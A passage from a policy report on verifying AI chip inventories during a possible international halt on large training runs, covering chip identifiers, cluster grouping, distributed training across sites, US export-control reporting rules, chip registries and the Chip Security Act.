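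### Comparing printed, electronic and cryptographic identifiers

| | Printed label | Number read by software | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | One per board, which may hold several chips | One per chip, if officials use the UUID | One per chip |
| Resistance to copying | Very low | Low if the operator controls the software | High, unless someone extracts the key |
| Power | Not needed | Needed | Needed, with a suitable main processor |
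| Network access | Not needed | Not needed on site | Needed to check certificates |
| Chips already sold | Nearly all | Nvidia's data center chips since about 2010 | Nvidia's H100 and later |

The need for power would be a problem during a halt, because operators would have switched many chips off. Unless officials let the operator restart those chips for each check, they could read only the labels. Spares would be even harder to check, because a 72-chip rack draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The ten racks in the earlier example's warehouse couldn't simply be plugged in there, so an inspector would probably have to take some of their modules to a test bench.

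Network access is less of an obstacle, because the chip can sign a report without an internet connection. Intel offers a service that can check Nvidia's chips with a local program, but the program still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. At a secret military site, an inspector could save the signed report on a laptop, if the hosts allowed it, and finish the checks elsewhere.

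Older chips are a more lasting problem because A100s lack the hardware for attestation, which Nvidia introduced with the H100's generation. It takes only about 1,000 A100s, which would fit in 129 servers, to match the 325 H100s needed for a hidden run. Some newer chips may also be unable to attest, because confidential computing requires particular Intel or AMD main processors, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. A server without one might need a new processor, or inspectors could move its GPUs to a suitable machine for the test.

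Chips without a usable key might still have a physical fingerprint. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognizing a GPU by small differences in memory timing between devices. The method needs no special hardware or key from the maker, and it can run on consumer cards. But officials could recognize a chip only if they had already measured it while they knew where it was.

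Nvidia's certificates also don't cover other companies' chips. Google designs and owns many of the chips it uses, so if those chips had certificates, the company under inspection would be vouching for its own chips.

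## Grouping chips into clusters

Even when officials have verified the identity of every chip, they may not know which chips can work together. Suppose one company has 10,000 H100s in a single cluster, and another has 10,000 spread over 625 offices, with 16 in each. Both inventories list the same number of chips and the same total TPP. But the single cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three days, while one office working alone would need five years.

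The difference arises because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. At each step, every chip processes its own share of the training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then average these proposed changes, called gradients, so that every copy of the model receives the same update before the next step. If the averaging takes too long, all the chips sit idle. Inference needs much less communication, so the 625 offices could serve users well without links between them.

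With the usual method of averaging, each participant sends about twice the size of the gradients at every step:

D ≈ 2 × P × b

D is the data sent, P is the number of parameters, and b is the number of bytes per gradient. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, D is about 34 gigabytes.

### Three levels of interconnect

The time to send 34 gigabytes depends on whether the interconnect runs inside a server or rack, across a building, or between sites. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server, tens of gigabytes a second between servers, and hundreds of megabits a second over the internet. A byte is eight bits, so a connection of 200 megabits a second carries only 0.025 gigabytes a second.

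The table applies these levels to the example. The speeds for the first three rows are typical of Nvidia's equipment.

| Level | Chips joined | Speed in each direction | Time to send 34 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an H100 server | 8 | 450 gigabytes a second per chip | 0.08 seconds |
| Inside a B200 rack | 72 | 900 gigabytes a second per chip | 0.04 seconds |
| Across a building | Tens of thousands | 50 gigabytes a second per chip | 0.7 seconds |
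| Between sites, at 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Any number | 0.25 to 0.6 gigabytes a second, shared by many chips | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Between sites, over a 200-megabit internet connection | Any number | 0.025 gigabytes a second per machine | 23 minutes |

Engineers divide a training run among chips according to how fast the chips can exchange data. Chips that share a single layer of the model communicate the most, so they are usually in the same server. Different servers can hold different layers, and whole copies of the model can be further apart. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model this way on 16,384 H100s.

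Distance alone is a poor guide to how fast data can move between sites. One pair of optical fibers can carry tens of terabits a second, about as much as 60 chips send at full speed over a network inside a building. A company that leases enough fiber can make two campuses work almost like one, while two neighboring buildings may be linked only by ordinary internet connections.

### What license records and serial numbers leave out

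A license can reveal the lowest level of grouping when the product is a complete rack. If the application describes 139 racks of 72 chips, officials know that the chips will arrive in groups of 72, but not whether the buyer will connect all the racks in one hall or spread them across several buildings. The switches and cables that would connect the racks are separate products, and the application for the chips doesn't have to list them.

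The total TPP doesn't help either, because it is the same however the buyer connects the chips.

A list of serial numbers alone contains even less information about which chips are in the same cluster. Chips with consecutive numbers may have gone to different customers, and a cluster may contain chips from several deliveries. A street address helps, but two tenants in one building may have separate networks, and one cluster may extend across two buildings with different addresses.

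### Data that reveal a cluster

Operators already keep most of the missing information, because they need it to run and repair their networks.

| Data | What they show | Who holds them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack and site of each chip | Which chips are close together | The operator | Neighboring racks may have separate networks |
| Network identifiers | Which chips share a network now | The operator, who can collect them with software | The operator could alter them |
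| Inventory of switches and optical links | How large a network the equipment could support | The operator for installed equipment, manufacturers and distributors for sales | Other computers use the same equipment |
| Network diagrams | How the parts connect, and how fast | The operator and the contractors who built the network | They may be out of date |
| Records of leased fiber | Which sites have fast links | Telecommunications companies and the operator | They omit fiber that the operator owns |

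The nvidia-smi program can report a cluster identifier and a "clique" number for chips on a shared network of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection inside servers and racks. Chips with the same two values can exchange data directly. The two values identify groups of up to 72 chips in current racks, but not the larger cluster that the racks form.

Officials need data from the network cards and switches to see how the building's network is connected. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network in which each card has its own permanent number and a control program keeps a map of the cards, switches and connections. On Ethernet, the other common type, switches can list the devices plugged into them. An operator could export the map or the lists and match the network cards to the servers in the inventory.

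Switches and cables are harder to explain away than a map that software produces. A switch passes data among the cables plugged into it. To join 10,000 chips at full speed with 64-port switches, a company needs about 313 switches connected to the servers, 313 in a second layer above those and 156 in a third. About 20,000 cables run between the switches, in addition to the 10,000 that lead to the chips. The company with 625 offices would need one small switch in each office and no cables between switches. If it had bought 20,000 long optical cables, inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

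This test has limits, because companies often save money by installing fewer links than full speed requires. A company could also say it bought the equipment for ordinary cloud computing. Sales records are therefore better for finding sites to inspect than for proving that a cluster exists.

Network diagrams would show most directly how chips are grouped into clusters, but operators have good reason to keep them secret because they would also help an attacker. Inspectors might have to study the diagrams on site and record only the number of chips in each cluster and the speed of its links. They could then test a few connections by sending data between randomly chosen chips.

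### The 12 million TPP threshold

US rules already contain a test that depends on how data centers are connected. The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to the computing power that covered customers, such as companies based in China, receive from one data center or from several "linked data centers". For H100s, this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The conversion agrees with one for an earlier US rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each. In other chips, the threshold is about 2,400 A100s, 330 B200s or 200 of the chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Those 200 chips would fill fewer than three racks.

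The test is new to export control. In 2009, BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Before November 2026, a data center could therefore rent a large cluster to a Chinese company without creating a license record of the rental.

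According to Morrison Foerster, the rule treats data centers as linked if a network lets them pool resources, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection can be enough, and the firm mentions no minimum speed or maximum distance. Three invented cases, each with one Chinese customer, show how such a definition might work.

If an operator supplies 300 H100s from each of three halls on one campus, the total is about 14.2 million TPP. The operator needs a license if the halls share a network and a system for assigning jobs, whether the campus counts as one data center or as three linked ones.

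Suppose an operator supplies 400 H100s from each of two sites joined by fiber, or about 12.7 million TPP in total. The sites are clearly linked if the operator moves jobs between them and keeps the same data at both. If the fiber carries only nightly backups, the sites replicate data without sharing resources or balancing workloads, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether they are linked. The operator could start using the same fiber for training without changing any equipment.

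In this case the numbers are the same, but the two sites share only an owner, and no private network joins them. Common ownership doesn't meet the description, and each site supplies only 6.3 million TPP, so the operator would probably not need a license under this test. The customer still has 800 H100s and could try to combine them over the internet. It could also rent 700 H100s from each of two unrelated companies.

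The threshold applies to the computing power that covered customers receive, not to the size of the cluster. A data center with 10,000 H100s could supply 500 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing power they supply to covered customers from the rest. Doing so would produce a useful record of which sites share a network, but only for operators with such customers.

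The threshold is also too high for a halt that bans runs of 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s could finish such a run in 39 days. BIS designed the rule to restrict computing power that covered companies could use to train or run advanced models, not to prevent every run above a fixed size.

### Training across distant sites

Whether the customer with two unlinked sites could really combine its chips depends on new training methods that need much less communication. Many of them build on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. The sites then compare their weights with those from the last exchange and average the changes:

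average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over the M sites of (old weights − new weights)

A further calculation uses this average to update the shared model, and every site continues from the updated version. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100. But the copies can drift apart between exchanges, which may make the final model worse.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found little sign of such a loss. They divided the model into 24 parts and exchanged one at each step in the background, so the chips could keep working. With eight groups of chips, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored about as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text tests,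 compared with 70.1 percent for the ordinary version.

The groups also no longer had to wait for one another. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the new method kept the equivalent of 88 percent of the cluster doing useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. The team trained the models on real chips but simulated the failures and the cluster. In a separate test over real long-distance connections, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions at 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

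Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over even slower links, using hardware they didn't own. Over 40 days, 330 volunteered machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, helped train it over the internet. Each machine held only part of the model, and the system compressed the data passing between the parts about a hundredfold. The system processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a centralized H100 cluster, and the model was nearly as good as one trained centrally.

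That run is already large enough to matter for a halt. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. The model trained on 500 billion tokens, which gives

6 × 8.6 × 10⁹ × 500 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10²² operations.

This exceeds the 10²² operations above which Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring. The pool had about as much peak computing power as 41 H100s, but no single home or office needed close to the equivalent of 16.

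Other results are less encouraging for training across sites. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model on three supercomputers that exchanged data every 1,000 steps. Communication added only 6 percent to the running time, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralized version. The study concludes that training across sites is useful for combining scattered computing time but does not yet compete with a single cluster.

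Bandwidth also remains a constraint. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that DiLoCo's exchanges use a lot of bandwidth and are easily disrupted by slow machines. It proposes a less rigid way of averaging, tested on models of up to a billion parameters. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines well-connected sites with groups of weaker machines that share one copy of the model. It reports that compressing the data sent between those machines modestly worsens results, but only tested this on models of 178 million to a billion parameters.

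### Whether grouping still matters

If training across sites works well at larger scales, grouping becomes less informative and the raw chip count more so. The tolerance of 325 H100s for a hidden run assumed an ordinary cluster. At 63 percent of its efficiency, a violator would need

325 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 516 H100s.

Scattering the chips would thus raise the number needed by about 60 percent, which is a small obstacle for a government with thousands of undeclared chips. The 10,000 H100s in 625 offices could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than five days, compared with three days in the single cluster. Officials would have made a serious mistake if they had approved the offices because each looked harmless. The chips need not match, since Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips in one run without losing quality.

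However, nobody has shown publicly that these methods work at the scale a halt would forbid. To reach 10²⁴ operations, the internet run would need almost 40 times as much computation, and Douillard and colleagues' run, which trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, would need about 33 times as much. Larger models also require more data to be sent at each exchange. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and would take almost an hour to send at 5 gigabits a second.

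Memory sets a minimum size for each group. In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At a typical ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁴ operations would train a model of about 91 billion parameters. Each copy would need about 1.5 terabytes, which takes at least 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so an office with 16 would be slightly too small. But a violator could train a smaller model on more data, or split the model across offices as Avraham and colleagues did.

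One of the more promising ways to let declared chips keep working during a halt also depends on grouping. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the bandwidth into and out of a group of perhaps 128 chips. The chips could communicate quickly with each other, but the external connection would carry only enough data to answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could enforce this only if they knew exactly which chips were in the group and that no other cable led out of it.

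Such a limit would make a forbidden run that uses the new methods less efficient, but might not stop it. Suppose the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, so they need 0.4 megabytes a second. If a violator compresses the change to each parameter to four bits, which Douillard and colleagues found harmless for a smaller model, the changes to a 91-billion-parameter model take up about 46 gigabytes. Sending them at that rate would take 32 hours, so the group could make about 68 exchanges in 90 days. The three supercomputers made only about 20 exchanges in their whole run, and their model still learned, though it was clearly worse.

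On balance, officials can use grouping to decide which sites to inspect first, but shouldn't use it to exempt chips from the count. A large cluster remains the fastest and best-tested way to train a model, so it deserves attention within hours of a halt. Small groups can wait longer, provided that officials add together all the chips one party could use. The number of chips and who owns them matter more than the speed of the links between them.

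### How quickly a company can regroup its chips

Records of how chips are grouped go out of date faster than most other parts of a census. If two racks already share a network, an operator can assign them to the same training run by changing software settings, which may take only minutes. Installing new cables takes longer, and moving servers to another building takes longer still, probably days or weeks for a few thousand chips.

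Some of the new training methods let machines join or leave without pausing the run. In the internet run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over the 40 days, or about 32 changes a day, so a list of the chips taking part could be out of date within hours. Douillard and colleagues increased the number of groups from four to as many as sixteen during a run and later released the extra ones. The run took 62 percent as long as it would have with four groups throughout, and the model was just as good.

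A record of grouping is recent enough if nobody could have regrouped the chips and finished a forbidden run since officials made it:

A < t + C / (N × p × u)

A is the age of the record and t is the time needed to regroup the chips. The last term is the earlier formula for training time. The table uses a limit of 10²⁴ operations and 40 percent utilization, and assumes that new cabling takes 14 days.

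| H100s that could be combined | Maximum age if they already share a network | Maximum age if they need new cabling |
|---|---|---|
| 325 | 90 days | 104 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 43 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 14 days |

A register that countries update every 90 days goes out of date too quickly to show how a large operator is using its chips. It would work better if it recorded the largest cluster that the existing cables allow, because cabling changes less often than software settings. If 10,000 H100s share a network, officials should list them as one cluster even if the operator has divided them among 50 customers.

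Advance notice could keep such a register accurate between updates. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone transfers chips. The August 2026 version of the US rules on CustomsMobile required some companies with a special authorization to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. Operators would also have to give notice of new fast connections between sites, because neither requirement would cover a company that links its sites without moving chips.

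## Building an inventory by serial number

Before officials can group chips into clusters, they need a list of the chips, and they have to keep it current as companies make, sell, repair and scrap chips every day. Each company that handles a chip reports what it did to a registry, and the latest report shows who holds the chip and where it is.

### A chip's life in the registry

The table sketches the entries that one of the 10,000 H200s in the imaginary Malaysian sale might collect.

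| Event | Who reports | What the entry records | Link to the license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging and test | Packaging or test company | Chip identifier, model, date, test result | None yet |
| Sale to a server maker | Chip designer and server maker | New holder, then the module and server that contain the chip | Only if this sale needed a license |
| Export | Exporter | Server numbers in each shipment, carrier, consignee | License number and number of the export filing |
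| Installation | Operator | Site, rack, slot, network and all identifiers | Through the server number |
| Transfer | Seller and buyer | New owner, operator or site | New license number, where the law requires a license |
| Repair | Operator and repair depot | Identifiers of the old and new chips, location of the old one | The new chip's entry cites the old chip's license |
| Retirement | Operator and a witness | Identifier, date and method of destruction | The entry closes, but the license number stays on file |

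The packaging or test company is the best source for a chip's first entry because it handles the chip at about the time the chip gets its permanent number. Few companies do this work, and export rules already apply to them. Foundries, which make the silicon, and packagers must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to show this for designers in countries that need a license. Foundries and packagers should therefore know which chips belong in a registry.

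Officials could check the first entries against the number of silicon wafers that the foundry used. If a wafer has room for 60 H200 dies and 50 of them work (an invented yield), the 10,000 chips take 200 wafers, or 12,000 possible dies. An error of one percentage point in the yield then changes the expected output by 120 chips. For a million chips, the same error changes it by 12,000, about 37 times the number needed for a hidden run. Wafer counts could expose a large fraud but couldn't replace an entry for each chip. The registry should also list chips that fail the test, or a company could write off good chips as scrap and sell them.

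The server maker supplies the link between the license, which counts servers, and the registry, which lists chips. It knows which modules it put into which server, so an official could follow this chain:

license number → export filing → server number → chip identifiers.

BIS would need exporters to add server serial numbers to their filings or send them separately with the filing number. Servers that leave from Taiwan have no US export filing, so their exporters would have to report directly to the registry.

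If police in a third country found an H200 server in a warehouse, they could also look up its serial number in the registry to see which license covered it and who was supposed to receive it. The registry would prevent double counting of re-exported chips, because each chip would have only one entry, even if that entry cited several licenses.

At installation, the operator uses software to read the identifiers and sends them to the registry, which compares them with the exporter's list. If only 9,992 chips appear, officials can see which server is missing.

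The seller and the buyer should both report a transfer, and the chip should stay on the seller's account until the buyer confirms. The seller would then have good reason to press a slow buyer to confirm, because it would still be responsible for the chip. The inventory should also include small sales. Scher and colleagues would exempt sets of up to 16 H100s, but 21 such sets would give a buyer 336 chips, enough for a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations.

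Repairs and retirement give a dishonest company a chance to keep chips off the list. It could report a working chip as broken, or shred a worthless board in its place. The witness should therefore read the identifier before the chip goes into the shredder. If the chip no longer responds, someone has to remove the heat sink and read the mark on the package.

The entries have to satisfy a simple balance:

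created = in use or storage + in transit + under repair + destroyed + missing.

A year after the sale, the registry might show 9,820 of the 10,000 chips in use or storage, none in transit, 80 under repair and 40 destroyed. That leaves 60 missing, well below 325, but officials could ask about each one by its identifier.

Late reports could cause larger gaps than dishonest ones. At recent growth rates, about a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would have been new in the last quarter of 2025, or 44,000 a day. If companies had seven days to report a sale, more than 300,000 H100-equivalents would be sold but not yet reported at any time. Exporters already file before a shipment leaves, and a registry for a halt should probably require a report before every large shipment.

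### Serial numbers in existing US reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743*, the part of US export law that covers special reports, already requires serial numbers for some computers and cameras, but not for AI chips. The table uses the December 2025 wording.

| Section | Goods | Items identified by | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 743.2 | High-performance computers sent to certain countries | Model and serial numbers | By the end of the month after export |
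| 743.3 | Some thermal imaging cameras, in exports of more than 100 | Model number, and serial number if the camera has one | Every six months |
| 743.9 | AI chips that foundries make for certain designers | Model and quantity only | Every three months |

Section 743.2 comes closest to what a registry needs, because each report lists serial numbers with the license number and the end user's name and address. Its history goes back to the defense bill for fiscal year 1998, in which Congress ordered officials to check powerful computers after delivery to certain countries. Lawmakers now want to use the same annual bill for AI chips.

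Whether section 743.2 reaches today's AI servers depends on their destination and speed. The destination must be in a group called Computer Tier 3, which includes China but not Malaysia, so the imaginary sale falls outside it. The speed test uses adjusted peak performance, or APP, which counts only calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second).

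The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type of supercomputer chip, and 0.3 for all others. Reports are due above the threshold in control number 4A003.b, which is 70. An H200 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a server with eight of them has an APP of

8 × 34 × 0.3 ≈ 82.

The higher weight would give 245, so the server passes the threshold with either weight. A complete H200 server shipped from the United States to China therefore appears to fall under section 743.2, and the exporter would have to report the server's serial number to BIS within about two months. These reports could be a useful source on the chips that BIS has approved for China. But loose modules for new servers fit the wording less well, and the section doesn't cover servers that go to China directly from a factory in another country.

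The test also misses some of the most powerful AI servers. Training doesn't need 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia sharply cut 64-bit performance in its B300 chip. An eight-chip B300 server performs about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives an APP of 3, or 9 with the higher weight. Its APP is far below the threshold, even though its TPP is more than three times that of the H200 server. BIS could fix this by using TPP instead of APP.

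The thermal camera rule is a better model for chips that need no license. Under Section 743.3, BIS gets the serial numbers of cameras that exporters send to certain friendly countries without an individual license, even though it never reviewed the sales. BIS could also ask for serial numbers in its new reports on AI chips for US-headquartered buyers in Malaysia and the other four countries.

For the chips themselves, section 743.9 requires foundries to report only the designer's details, product names and quantities. Foundries can also leave out sales to designers that BIS has both approved and authorized. Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company are on the approved list, so the reports may omit most of the AI chips that foundries make.

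The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *15 CFR Part 743* still contained all three sections in August 2026. BIS lists Part 743 among the parts that its November rule amends, presumably to add the reports on US-headquartered buyers. The January rule in the Federal Register sets a condition that every shipment to China must meet before it leaves the United States. BIS could require a list of chip identifiers at the same point.

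### Identifiers on missiles

The United States and Russia tracked long-range missiles and heavy bombers by unique identifier under the New START nuclear treaty, which ran from 2011 to February 2026. Each side assigned a number to every missile and bomber, deployed or not, and gave the list to the other side. They exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as when a missile moved to another base or was destroyed. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and compare the numbers they found with the list.

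Much like entries in a chip registry, these notifications let each side follow a missile from the factory to its destruction without watching it constantly. The identifiers made substitution risky, because an inspector who found an unlisted number, or the same number in two places, had evidence of a violation. Each side could also choose its own numbers, so neither had to accept the other's labels or electronics.

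A chip registry has to track far more items than New START did, but it can have more errors. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the imaginary sale alone involves 10,000 chips. One missile can destroy several cities, so the treaty had little room for error, whereas a halt could tolerate a few hundred missing chips per party.

New START also shows how such a system can fail. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States still had the old list, but it became less useful with each unreported move. A list of chips would become outdated faster, because companies sell so many new chips every quarter.

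### Proposals for a chip registry

Proposals for an AI chip registry go back to at least 2023. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are training, so that inspectors could check how a developer had trained its model. A developer could evade this by training on chips inspectors didn't know about. Shavit therefore wanted a directory of chip owners, so that inspectors could tell whether a developer had left out any of its chips.

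Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald recommended a registry for another reason in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, which CNAS published later that year. They wanted to make it harder for buyers abroad to resell chips secretly, which only requires tracking exported chips. Shavit's registry also has to include chips that are never exported. So does a registry for a halt, because a forbidden run could take place in Texas as easily as in Johor.

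Later proposals differ mainly in who would keep the list. Scher and colleagues would have each country keep its own, while CSET would have a single body do it. For export enforcement, BIS is the obvious choice because it already has the license files. If the United States and China agreed to a halt, neither BIS nor Nvidia would be acceptable to both sides, so the two countries would probably need separate registers and a treaty body to compare them.

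In 2025, CNAS proposed that chip companies verify addresses and audit distributors. This would require less, but it could supply much of the same information. If Nvidia knew the final address of each server and distributors had to prove where they had sent their stock, a government could build a registry from the companies' records. The quality of that information would depend on the companies' incentive to collect it, which is one argument for requiring these checks by law.

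### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is the closest of these ideas to becoming US law. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Its definition of the mechanism includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the destination approved for the end user.

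An inventory by serial number is one of about four options the Commerce Department would choose among. It could instead pick ping-based location verification, which would not require anyone to compile a list. Even if it chose inventories, an auditor might only count racks, so the department would have to specify that auditors record each chip's identifier.

Section 6(c) matters more for a halt. It would allow the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would come close to a registry for chips abroad. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, argues that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it for verification. This seems right, since officials can seldom reconstruct years of resales afterward, and a department with few staff may well skip an optional task.

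Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. A registry would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the company could still hide chips it had never declared. The auditors would then find every chip on their list and no others.

The bill would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would therefore leave out chips that stay in the United States, and chips already abroad unless someone transfers them. If the Malaysian cloud group had bought its servers before the Act and then sold 200 of them to a neighbor, the Act could cover those 200 but not the other 1,050.

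The department would have a year to require the first security mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the May 2025 version, and a year to write a rule on reporting tampering and failed checks. An assessment of better mechanisms would be due after two years, and the department could take two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, those improvements might not be compulsory until December 2030. Even the first year's delay would leave a large gap in a registry. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold annually, companies will sell 1.5 times as much computing power in that year as in all earlier years together.

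The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Rehman wrote in November that negotiators were still discussing whether to include the Act and that the final text was due in December.

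On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support matters because his committee handles export controls. Congress nearly always passes the defense bill, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

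### Registering chips already sold

A law that covered only new chips would still reach most of the stock fairly soon. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and old chips stay in use, the share of computing power sold before the registry began is

share after t years = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ,

which is 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three. But the number of old chips wouldn't fall just because new ones outnumbered them. A halt needs them on the list too.

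Makers' records are the best place to start. Nvidia knows which modules it shipped to which server maker, and its factory tests should link each module to its chips. The server maker knows which customer bought the finished server. Warranty claims and support contracts can supply a more recent address, because a company that wants a replacement has to give a serial number and a delivery address. These records become less useful once the warranty ends or the owner resells the server.

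When a company designs chips for its own use, outsiders must rely almost entirely on the owner's declaration. Google is the main case, since the chips it designs make up roughly a fifth of the world total. Foundries and packagers could report how many chips they made for Google, but not which building each one went to.

The next table divides the end-of-2025 stock into groups using Epoch AI's ownership and smuggling estimates. The last column is a judgment about what share of each group would still have no confirmed holder after a serious effort to register it.

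| Group | Share of stock | Best source | Without a confirmed holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Owners' equipment records, checked against makers' records | Less than 1% |
| Other owners outside China | About 21% | Makers' shipping and warranty records, then declarations | 5–20% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | About 5% | Declarations to the Chinese government | Few with China's cooperation, nearly all without it |
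| Holders of smuggled chips | About 3% | Makers' records of the first buyer | Nearly all |

With China's cooperation, these figures leave about 4 to 8 percent of the stock without a confirmed holder, or 800,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Without it, the share is about 9 to 13 percent. Even 800,000 H100-equivalents is about 2,500 times what a hidden run needs. Chipmakers could still identify many of these chips and their first buyers, so officials would know which serial numbers to look for and whom to ask first.

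The Megaspeed case suggests that tracing can be harder than this, since more than a third of the chips the company imported were missing from Nvidia's catalog. A cloud company that nobody suspects of smuggling should have fewer gaps.

Owners will declare more chips if they gain something by it. A maker could refuse repairs and software updates for unregistered chips, and a government could promise not to punish owners who come forward within, say, 90 days. For new chips, the registry could charge a $1,000 deposit on each chip and refund it when a witness certifies the chip's destruction. The owner of 10,000 chips would have $10 million at stake. BIS also has some leverage over foreign governments. Its November rule lists import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

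### Cost, secrecy and distrust

The paperwork would be cheap compared with the chips. If a technician paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to register an eight-chip server, each registration costs $10. The world's stock at the end of 2025 would fill about 2.5 million such servers, so registering all of it would cost about $25 million. If one chip in a hundred needed an hour of follow-up, that would add $12 million. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips are worth roughly $600 billion. These estimates leave out inspections and registry staff, but even ten times the cost would be less than 0.1% of the chips' value.

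The number of entries isn't a serious obstacle either. US states register more than 280 million vehicles, each with its own identification number. A chip registry would start with at most tens of millions of entries, though it would need more frequent updates, and the chips' owners would be companies with much more to hide than vehicle owners.

The chip industry has opposed the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements. But according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, as summarized by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the requirements were technically doable. That weakens any claim that tracking can't work, though it doesn't address companies' worries about what happens to the information.

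A registry would contain trade secrets. A rival could use it to work out Nvidia's sales to each customer, or how much computing power a competitor was about to switch on. License applications are confidential, but the approvals for China still became public, and companies might reasonably expect the contents of a registry to become public too.

Thieves and attackers could also use the list. A single H200 server costs about $250,000, and an entry would show thieves which warehouse holds the spares. A hostile army could look up the location of every cluster. The list would add little risk for the largest sites, since anyone can already find them on satellite images. Small sites, spare parts and military clusters are more sensitive, and inspectors would also have the most trouble finding them without a list.

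One way to reduce the danger is for operators to keep the detailed entries and give the registry only a fingerprint of each:

fingerprint = Hash(chip identifier, site, random number).

A hash is a calculation that turns data into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The operator can't change an entry later without changing its code. When an inspector picks an entry, the operator reveals the three inputs (the chip's identifier, its site and a random number), and the inspector checks that they give the same code. Without the random number, a thief could guess identifiers and sites until a code matched.

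Because of the random number, a chip declared at two sites would also have two different fingerprints, so the registry wouldn't reveal the duplicate. To prevent this, the operator could add a second code made from the chip's identifier and a secret key that all operators' equipment shared but nobody could read. The same chip would then always give the same code, though both sides in a halt would have to trust the equipment. Simpler protection might be enough for a domestic registry, which a government could split among several offices while logging every search.

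Foreign buyers may suspect that a US registry is a step toward controlling their chips remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, soon after US lawmakers had called for tracking features. Chow reports that Beijing condemned the July 2026 plan for the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains. A list of serial numbers requires no new hardware and can't switch off a chip or transmit data. But it would show Washington who had bought what, and some buyers might choose Chinese chips to avoid that. They would have less reason to do so if each country kept its own registry, as with the missile lists.

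## Checking an inventory against the chips

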